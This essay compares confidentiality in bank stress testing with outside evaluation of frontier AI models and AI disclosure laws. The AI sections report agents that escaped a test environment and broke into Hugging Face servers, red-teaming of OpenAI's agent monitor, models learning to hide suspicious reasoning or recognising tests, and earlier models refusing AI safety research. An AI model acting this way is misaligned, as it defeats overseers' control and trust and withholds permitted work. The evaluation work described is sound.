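Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, the two Irish banks in the European exercise, both passed. Four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion international rescue, largely because of losses in its banks. In March 2011 the Central Bank of Ireland ran a harsher test, published much more detail, and concluded that the same two banks needed another €18.5 billion.

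The European supervisors named the banks and published their results, but the test was too lenient, so secrecy alone does not explain the Irish failure. For instance, the test applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading, and not to the larger amounts they planned to keep. More detail on loan losses would have helped outsiders notice such leniency in a particular bank's result, but it could not have fixed the test itself.

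The promise of public money also made the US results more believable. Frame and colleagues call it critical to the test's success, because a bank that could not raise capital from investors could get it from the Treasury. US officials could therefore report a large capital shortage without causing a bank to fail. European officials whose governments had no money ready had more reason to hope that the banks would pass.

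### When a published finding can cause a run

Publicity can harm a bank that might otherwise have survived. In 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a US government agency, began lending to troubled banks, and bank failures slowed for a time. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* describes how a law passed that July required the agency to report its borrowers' names, which Congress quickly released. Banks then avoided the loans for fear of looking weak, and a larger wave of runs and failures followed.

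Publishing test results can also discourage banks from sharing risk. Suppose one of two banks will lose $10 billion and nobody knows which. Both would agree to split the loss. Once a regulator names the unlucky bank, the other has no reason to agree. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows that disclosure can destroy such arrangements, but also that banks sometimes need some disclosure before they will share risks at all. The United States in 2009 looks more like the second case, because distrust had already spread to sound banks.

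US law gives much stronger protection to what examiners learn during their ordinary work. This confidential supervisory information includes their reports, their ratings of a bank and their letters telling it to correct problems. The bank generally may not release these documents, even to show investors a favourable one. FOIA has a separate exemption for them, so the arguments over trade secrets and competitive harm rarely arise.

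Part of the justification for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. Examiners spend weeks inside a bank and rely on its staff to explain doubtful loans and problems the bank has not finished fixing. The law can compel the bank to hand over records, but it is much harder to make employees raise concerns that nobody has asked about. Examiners may also write more bluntly if they do not expect reporters to read their letters to the bank.

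The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a test of that argument. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. The Fed then published many of the confidential papers with its review, which Barr led. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. They included criticism of how it managed interest-rate risk and its supply of ready cash, the two weaknesses that brought it down. Investors and depositors had seen none of this criticism.

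But they could have read about the losses in the bank's accounts, which showed that its long-term bonds were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid for them, nearly as much as its $16 billion of shareholders' equity. Few people reacted until the bank announced on 8 March that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Publishing the examiners' findings might have alerted them sooner, but it might equally have started the run in 2022.

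An earlier warning would at least have put pressure on the bank to raise capital while it still could. It would also have put pressure on the Fed, whose review concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Secrecy had concealed the supervisors' slowness as well as the bank's weaknesses. The Fed published the papers within seven weeks of the bank's failure, when doing so carried little risk of a run, but it is harder to find a safe time to publish findings about a bank that is still open.

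### The banks ask for the Fed's models

Silicon Valley Bank had not yet become subject to the Fed's own stress test. For banks that were, the Fed had used the results since 2020 to help set capital requirements. Each bank must hold a stress capital buffer on top of the ordinary minimum. To calculate the buffer, the Fed measures how far the bank's core capital ratio (its most dependable capital divided by its risk-weighted assets) falls in the test, then adds a year of planned dividends. If the ratio falls from 13% to 10.5% and dividends would use up another 0.5%, the buffer is 3%.

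A bank could therefore face a higher requirement because of equations it was not allowed to read. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would propose publishing its models and taking comments on them. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, later said that it had made this commitment "in an effort to avoid litigation" (Federal Reserve, 2025). Industry groups still sued that December, complaining of opaque models and volatile results (Hintze, 2026). The plaintiffs included the American Bankers Association, the Ohio Bankers League and the Bank Policy Institute (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025).

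On 24 October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose the change. The staff memo, Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), describes an annual routine:

1. The Fed publishes full documentation of its models, including the equations, their coefficients, the known limitations and the alternatives it considered.
2. It takes comments on any material change to a model before using it.
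3. Around 15 October, it publishes the next scenarios and allows at least 30 days for comments.
4. It settles the scenarios by 15 February and then runs the test.

The staff expected that banks could plan their capital better, academics could suggest improvements, and investors could judge a bank's risks more accurately. They also acknowledged that banks might all come to rely on the Fed's models, and that the Fed might be slow to change a model while risks built up in assets the model treated leniently.

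The proposal addresses part of what went wrong at OFHEO. It treats a change as "material" if it would move any bank's projected core capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1. But only a new model or a conceptual change to an old one counts as a change, so the Fed apparently does not have to wait for comments if it merely re-estimates an existing model on recent data. That kind of update would have given OFHEO its extra nine months, but adding credit scores would probably have required a comment period.

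### Barr's dissent

Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. His alternative, which he had suggested a month earlier, was to stop using the stress test to set capital buffers, according to Orrick's *Fed’s Barr calls for preserving ‘dynamism’ and ‘credibility’ in bank stress testing* (2025). In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimated, as with assets A and B. Banks might also buy temporary protection against the losses in the test, even if they could not maintain that protection in a real crisis.

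He expected the comments to push toward lower loss estimates. A bank has good reason to object when a model overstates its losses, but not when the model understates them. Academics and consumer groups can comment, but they have less money at stake and cannot see the banks' detailed loan data. If the Fed answers mainly the objections it receives, capital requirements will gradually fall even if each correction is reasonable on its own.

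Barr thought the drift had already begun. The proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios in 2024 or 2025 by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion by his estimate. The Fed expected changes to its model of bank revenue to offset most of this, and said total requirements would not change materially. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model would depend partly on the banks' own estimates.

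His most practical objection was that the Fed had published the models while still taking comments on whether it should. If the comments persuaded it that disclosure was a mistake, it could make the models secret again only by changing them substantially. A cautious regulator could have published an old model first, or taken comments on disclosure before releasing the equations.

### The 2026 test and the final rule

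The Fed published its proposed 2026 scenarios in October 2025 but based the test on the banks' balance sheets at the end of December. Banks therefore had about two months to rearrange their holdings to suit the scenarios. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Lisa Cook, another governor, acknowledged this danger but thought the Fed had reduced it by deciding that the 2026 results would not change any bank's capital buffer.

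The Fed's proposal would fix the problem for later scenarios by using balance sheets from 30 September, about two weeks before the scenarios are published. It includes no similar protection for the models, which banks can study all year.

In February 2026 the Fed finalized the stress test scenarios for 32 banks, based on a recession in which unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). It kept the existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could correct its models in response to comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented again, saying that this was the stagnation he had warned of and that the buffers were frozen at "outdated levels" that did not reflect the banks' current risks. A one-year delay is much less serious than OFHEO's six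 years without an update, but it came before the new procedure had taken effect.

In that June's test, the banks' combined core capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest decline since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020. The banks may have become safer, or the test may have become easier, as Barr believed. The size of the decline doesn't show which, but outsiders who can read the models now have a better chance of finding out.

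On 30 September 2026 the Fed finalized the changes, again by a vote of 6–1. It will now take comments each year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. It will also average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging begins in 2028, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*), and the Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements.

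Averaging makes the requirement steadier but slower to respond. If a bank's measured buffer rises from 3% to 5%, its requirement rises only to 4% in the first year. That delay is reasonable if the jump came from a quirk in the scenario, but it leaves the requirement too low if the bank has really become more dangerous.

### Who gains from each secret

The banks welcomed openness about the Fed's models because it helps them plan, challenge errors that cost them money and, if Barr is right, choose assets whose risks the models underestimate. Chemical and drug companies fought disclosure of their own files for equally practical reasons. A firm's enthusiasm for transparency is therefore weak evidence that an independent inspector will benefit.

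Under the new rule, banks learn much more about how the Fed tests them, but the public learns little more about the banks. An economist can now read the equations and criticise an assumption, which Kupiec could not do, but still cannot run the whole test because the banks' detailed loan data remain confidential. The Fed also proposed to stop collecting supporting documents that it said it no longer needed, which averaged more than 10,000 pages for each bank that had to submit them.

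The banks' complaint is self-interested, but a company has a good claim to know how the government calculated the capital it must hold. Bowman's argument for due process is hard to answer as long as the test sets a legal requirement. But the Fed also wants the test to uncover weaknesses that nobody has thought of, and a predictable test is worse at doing that.

Under Barr's alternative, the Fed would set capital buffers by some other method and could keep changing the stress test to look for new dangers without giving banks advance notice. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, a group that favours stricter financial regulation, reportedly also wants the Fed to use stress tests as a flexible tool for supervisors. Banks would have less reason to game such a test and a weaker claim to see its equations. But supervisors would then have to act on the results themselves,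 and they moved too slowly at Silicon Valley Bank despite having 31 open findings there.

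## What evaluators of frontier AI models may see and may publish

A regulator can order a chemical company or a bank to hand over records, but most outside evaluators of frontier AI models have no such power over developers. The developer decides whether an evaluation happens, which version of the model the evaluators may use, what they may read and, in many cases, what they may publish.

Some evaluators test a model before release by running their own tasks on it. Others review the developer's account of the risks and judge whether the evidence supports it. Evaluators include METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models scheme against the people in charge of them; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. METR has published the most about its terms of work.

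METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is one such review. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. On 11 February 2026 it gave a draft to a small METR team. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. The next day METR submitted an updated review to Anthropic for clearance, and it published the review on 12 March.

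METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But the public had already been using the model for weeks, so the review came too late to affect its release. METR wrote that the lack of major incidents during those weeks added to its confidence.

### What each level of access can show

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access to the model itself into levels:

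| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product | Roughly what ordinary users can get from it | Whether safeguards are hiding a dangerous ability |
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | That the model can do something dangerous | Whether it would do so under requests nobody tried |
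| Grey-box | Also see some internal data and train the model further on chosen examples | How likely rare behaviour is, and a firmer upper limit on ability | Behaviour that only a full look inside would expose |
| White-box | Read and change the model's internal states, and test its safety filters separately | Some hidden behaviour that no amount of questioning reveals | How the company trained the model, uses it and monitors it |

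With black-box access, it is hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous behavior. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who tries 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then chooses one. With grey-box access, an evaluator can read those probabilities and estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear, but still has to think of the right request.

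Charnock and colleagues also count some special arrangements as black-box access. A developer may provide a version of the model without safety training, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or show the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Without these, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model cannot do something or is refusing to do it.

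To answer questions about the company, evaluators need access to documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues grade how much a developer might disclose about its own tests. At the lowest level, the developer gives yes-or-no assurances. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once did this when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At the next level, the developer describes its methods and sample sizes, and at the highest it provides full reports and transcripts.

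A transcript can show that a reassuring score came from a poor test, or that the developer ran the test only with the safeguards on. It may also help an evaluator judge whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test. Apollo raised that concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Time also limits what evaluators can learn. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer period may delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets.

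### What the contract lets an evaluator say

Evaluators usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything private. This is reasonable, since a developer would otherwise have to trust strangers with its secrets. The agreement restricts evaluators more if the developer may block the whole report than if it may only remove confidential details.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and wrote that no other report on its website had required such approval. The condition is troubling because a communications department exists to protect a company's reputation, and protecting a reputation does not justify confidentiality. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what had been removed: details of METR's questions to OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's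 reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of it affected the conclusions.

Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of its Opus 4.6 report, but it used the clearance process only to have METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about how the model's training had changed. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future contracts to let developers remove sensitive details but not block publication.

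METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and could not veto the public report. But each company could redact or anonymise information about itself, and until it had approved its private information for publication, it could withdraw without any public announcement.

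If companies can withdraw from an assessment without the report disclosing it, the report can mislead even if every sentence is true. Suppose ten companies join and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave, the published report covers eight companies and shows serious problems at one, or 12.5% instead of 30%. Antidepressants looked better in the same way because some trials went unpublished. There is no evidence that any company left METR's assessment, but under these terms a reader could not know whether one had.

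METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with developers informally influenced what it published. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. An editor might make the same cuts for good reasons, but the motive METR gave makes it harder to assume that an unused veto has no effect.

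An evaluator may also be unable to say what a developer refused to show. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes rules under which staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames and base any comment on a developer only on public information. The rules also warn staff against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because if they denied having access to one model and then declined to answer about another, a listener could guess that METR had access to the second. This precaution is sensible, but it also hides developers' refusals to give access.

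### Checking the redactions

In October 2025 Anthropic published its first report on sabotage risk, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers Claude Opus 4. The report describes itself as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR, which read both the redacted and unredacted versions.

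METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions on four points:

1. How much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind.
2. Whether the reasons it gave were accurate.
3. Whether it had struck a fair balance between its own interests and the public's.
4. Whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

For most of the history of US chemical law, nobody outside the company routinely did even the second of these. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This information helped persuade METR that Opus 4 had limited abilities and that the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates, so it had to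 trust Anthropic, and readers had to trust METR.

In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though Anthropic had accurately called it commercially sensitive. METR would have described the fifth redaction as protecting the company's operational security as well as the public. Overall, METR judged that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought that part of one passage could have been published with little harm.

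These reviews covered only text that Anthropic had written and then blacked out. Anthropic also privately told METR things that were not in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included them. A reader of the report cannot see that anything is missing, as with the studies absent from the EU's pesticide files.

METR sometimes achieved more by asking questions than by reading. In 2025 it gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them without behaving any better. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

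METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account broadly matched those answers. For many other claims, it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. It could publish its questions but not the answers.

### Facts, analysis and private evidence

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that people confuse two jobs when they discuss outside assessment. One is generating facts, for example by testing whether a model can write a working cyberattack. The other is analysing evidence, which means judging what all the available facts imply about the risk. He thinks the two jobs require different skills and that outsiders need to generate only a small share of the relevant facts.

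If he is right, wider access to models would not be enough. An evaluator could have complete white-box access and still be unable to judge whether a company monitors its agents properly. An analyst with every company document could judge that without running the model, but would have to trust the company to report the facts honestly.

Shlegeris also describes assessors who read private evidence and publish a conclusion that depends on it, but not the evidence itself. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an accusation and intends to find a milder term. The label applies when an assessor writes, in effect, that private facts make things look fine, but not when the assessor publishes a plain fact that readers must take on trust.

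METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report contains examples of both. Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, which had refused especially often in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. METR objected that Anthropic had not explained the change, but dropped the objection after Anthropic explained it privately. Readers therefore know that an explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was. METR also reported that a scan of Anthropic's training environments for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had disclosed this privately too, but because METR published the figure, readers can judge its significance themselves.

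Some of the information kept secret in testing belongs to the tester rather than the company. Shlegeris puts the dangerous-capability tests run by METR and the UK AI Security Institute in this category. The reason for the secrecy is similar to the Fed's reason for hiding its stress-test models.

He also sees no easy way to rate a developer that discloses too little. An assessor who makes a best guess rewards companies for hiding bad facts. Assuming the worst gives companies a reason to be open, but the rating may be wrong. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers, once marked Google down on security for disclosing little about it, which made the ratings less credible to some staff at Google DeepMind.

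### Inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They were originally due to stay two days, but OpenAI twice invited them back because the data had been too limited.

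METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers of redacted EPA files had no such assurance. But the assessor decides what counts as important. METR made a similar statement in the *Frontier Risk Report* and admitted that companies had removed interesting supporting details that it did not think worth flagging.

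METR and Redwood had wider access in a second exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, when one researcher from each tested the system that OpenAI used to watch its own agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the researchers could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. They could not have learned from black-box testing how much of the agents' work the system covered.

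METR and Redwood Research wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and in October published a much shorter account. Withholding the full report is easy to defend, because it concerned ways to defeat a safety system that was still in use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR called the exercise a pilot of deep access and not an attempt at full public transparency. OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed all the identified weaknesses affecting its working safeguards. METR had not checked this, so the public has only OpenAI's word that it closed those gaps.

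After a similar exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) gave the company a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to only some of its own staff. Most METR employees therefore could not read their colleague's findings.

Access of this depth depends on employees who are willing to talk, so a dispute at OpenAI that autumn matters to evaluators. On 1 October 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) gives the company's first explanation, that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports the allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

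The three denied it in an open letter on 8 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts:

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak: OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni: they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | A "breach of trust" after an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information |
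| Conduct | Korbak: talking to METR was his job. The letter: Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material | No public details of what the three had shared |
| Effect on safety work | Colleagues may now be afraid to disagree openly | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it cannot disclose, since a company can welcome an investigator and still forbid staff to share certain documents. But Korbak says he received no further details. Other employees may decide it is safest to say little if someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can lose that job over how he did it, without a public explanation of the limit he crossed. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

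### FrontierMath and the undisclosed sponsor

A contract can also hide who paid for a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch disclosed only in December that OpenAI had funded the work, when OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role.

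OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch kept some back for checking and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the rest. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. But a secret test is usually hidden from the company being tested, and OpenAI could see most of this one. Outsiders did not know that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch accepted the kind of secrecy that Cochrane's reviewers had refused over Tamiflu, and for several weeks readers treated its benchmark as independent of the developers.

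### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three uses for it. An assessor can confirm that the developer's own tests were sound, examine the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biological weapons. The Forum wants assessors to judge independently, but also to sign confidentiality agreements, prove they can keep data secure and receive only the information they need.

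It also points out that an outsider often cannot repeat a developer's test exactly. Doing so may require secret techniques or computer systems that the company cannot safely share, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. Few organisations have the skills, and detailed evaluations take up a lot of the developer's staff time.

The security worry has some basis. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see a model's word probabilities may work out details of its size and design, and that an evaluator who serves several developers might carry know-how from one to another. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems. The key worked only for models already open to the public, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A better-equipped attacker might find a small nonprofit an easier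 target than the developer.

But these dangers depend heavily on how the evaluator gets access. METR read OpenAI's code without publishing it, and evaluators can work on a developer's premises or through secure computing systems. The rule of minimum information is harder to defend if the developer alone decides what the minimum is, because the developer may not know which of its documents would reveal a mistake. Anthropic, for example, believed it had put negligible pressure on its model's chain of thought until METR asked for details.

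### Which old problems have reappeared

As in the older industries, outsiders receive a conclusion they cannot check. After the Elk River spill, toxicologists had the same difficulty with Eastman's summary of its rat study. An AI review has an advantage over that summary because someone outside the company has read the withheld material, but the advantage shrinks when the reviewer depends on the company for its next invitation. In May 2026, METR drew on private evidence from its Opus 4.6 review when it reviewed another Anthropic report, so a newcomer could not easily have replaced METR.

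Chemical companies routinely made baseless confidentiality claims, but there is much less evidence that AI developers do. METR mostly agreed with the redactions it checked at Anthropic. But that is a tiny sample from a company that volunteered for the check, and developers that don't invite anyone to read their redactions could be much worse.

No one has shown that an AI developer used confidentiality to hide a dangerous test result. Pesticide companies left studies of brain damage out of their EU applications, but those applications could be compared with the ones filed in the United States. Voluntary evaluations of AI models do not produce a second set of files to compare, and outside evaluators have mostly seen what developers chose to show them, so they would have had trouble finding a similar case.

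It is also unknown how often developers refuse evaluators' requests. EPA's consultants could count the confidentiality claims in the agency's files, but AI evaluators keep no comparable public record of what they asked to see and what developers refused. METR's rules also discourage its staff from confirming even a single gap in their access.

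## What AI laws let developers withhold

METR and other outside evaluators mostly see what developers agree to show them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to disclose some information but let them withhold part of it. A broad duty to publish achieves little if its exceptions are equally broad, so an inspector has to read the exceptions as closely as the duties.

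### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

1. Publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
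2. Publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months.
4. Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days.

A developer may redact from the documents it publishes whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction, justify it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing and roughly why, which they often could not under the old chemical law.

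But the developer has to explain its redactions only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can cite the same concerns to withhold the explanation. No official routinely receives the unredacted text or reviews the reasons. Hattingh compared four state bills in September 2025 and found that only California's gave the attorney general no express right to request the full version. California's final law also lacks that right, so the attorney general would presumably have to obtain the text through an investigation or a lawsuit.

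Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. An unnecessary redaction could make a published document non-compliant, and a false explanation for one might count as a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. Even without that exemption, if the attorney general successfully challenged one bad redaction in a hundred, the expected penalty for each would be at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer.

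The right to redact covers only published documents, as Martinez points out, so a developer cannot use it to black out what it sends to the Office of Emergency Services. But the office receives only the developer's own summary of its internal assessments. The public cannot request those summaries or the incident reports, because the law exempts both from California's public-records act. This secrecy is automatic, whereas chemical companies at least had to mark a filing as confidential. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents.

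SB 53 also bars developers from using a contract or policy to stop employees who handle the most serious safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The provision does not mention private evaluators, so it apparently would not protect an employee who took the same concern to METR.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the original article with a new one modelled largely on SB 53.

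New York copied California's grounds for redaction, its requirement that developers justify redactions, and its five-year retention period. It gave developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days, and raised the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million. It did not copy California's protections for employees.

The amendments made it harder for officials to check what developers redact. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the December version required developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, which could have compared them with the published versions. According to Davis Polk, the final Act only requires developers to keep the unredacted information.

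A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to fix some of this. It will review risk assessments and incident reports, and the department can make rules. Large developers must pay a share of the cost of administering the Act, so the office may avoid the funding shortage that helped stop EPA from checking chemical companies' claims.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

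The EU relies more on disclosure to its regulator than on publication. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, and to give that documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks (large-scale dangers to health, safety or society) and report serious incidents. The public gets a summary of the training material.

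Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code. The developer does not first have to mark the information as confidential or substantiate that it is. The article makes an exception for disclosures permitted by the EU's directive on trade secrets, such as exposing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

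The Act does not let a developer refuse the Commission access on grounds of confidentiality. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, request access to source code, and evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include supplying misleading information. An expert the Commission appoints could therefore see much more than METR can insist on seeing, but Article 78 would restrict what the expert could publish.

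Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter must give the AI Office their risk framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They may redact only what national-security law requires. They need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information from the summaries. The code does not require them to mark or explain what they removed, so the public may learn less from a European summary than from a Californian document with visible redactions.

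An outsider could ask the Commission for the full papers under the EU's general law on access to documents, which forced the release of drug companies' trial reports. But the rule on emissions into the environment, which led to the release of the glyphosate studies, does not obviously apply to an AI model. So the requester would probably have to persuade the Commission or a court that the public interest outweighs the developer's commercial interest.

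### The federal testing framework

The US federal government is itself keeping secret the rules under which it would inspect AI models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that technology companies and policy groups were already worried in July about the government's lack of openness. The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

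Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under FOIA and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, and which customers may use them, without legislation or outside oversight. The government soon produced 132 pages of records, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", as the AI critic Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

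Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September but that the administration still declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 of the records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

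| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law and the privacy of official deliberations |
| A draft executive order, which the government cites as its record on legal authority | 7 | Privacy of official deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before release | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and confidential commercial information |

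Only the last group involves companies' commercial secrets. The government said it had derived the partners' names from developers' confidential customer lists. Customer lists are conventional trade secrets, so that claim is plausible for at least some of the names. But the government did not rely on commercial confidentiality to withhold the framework.

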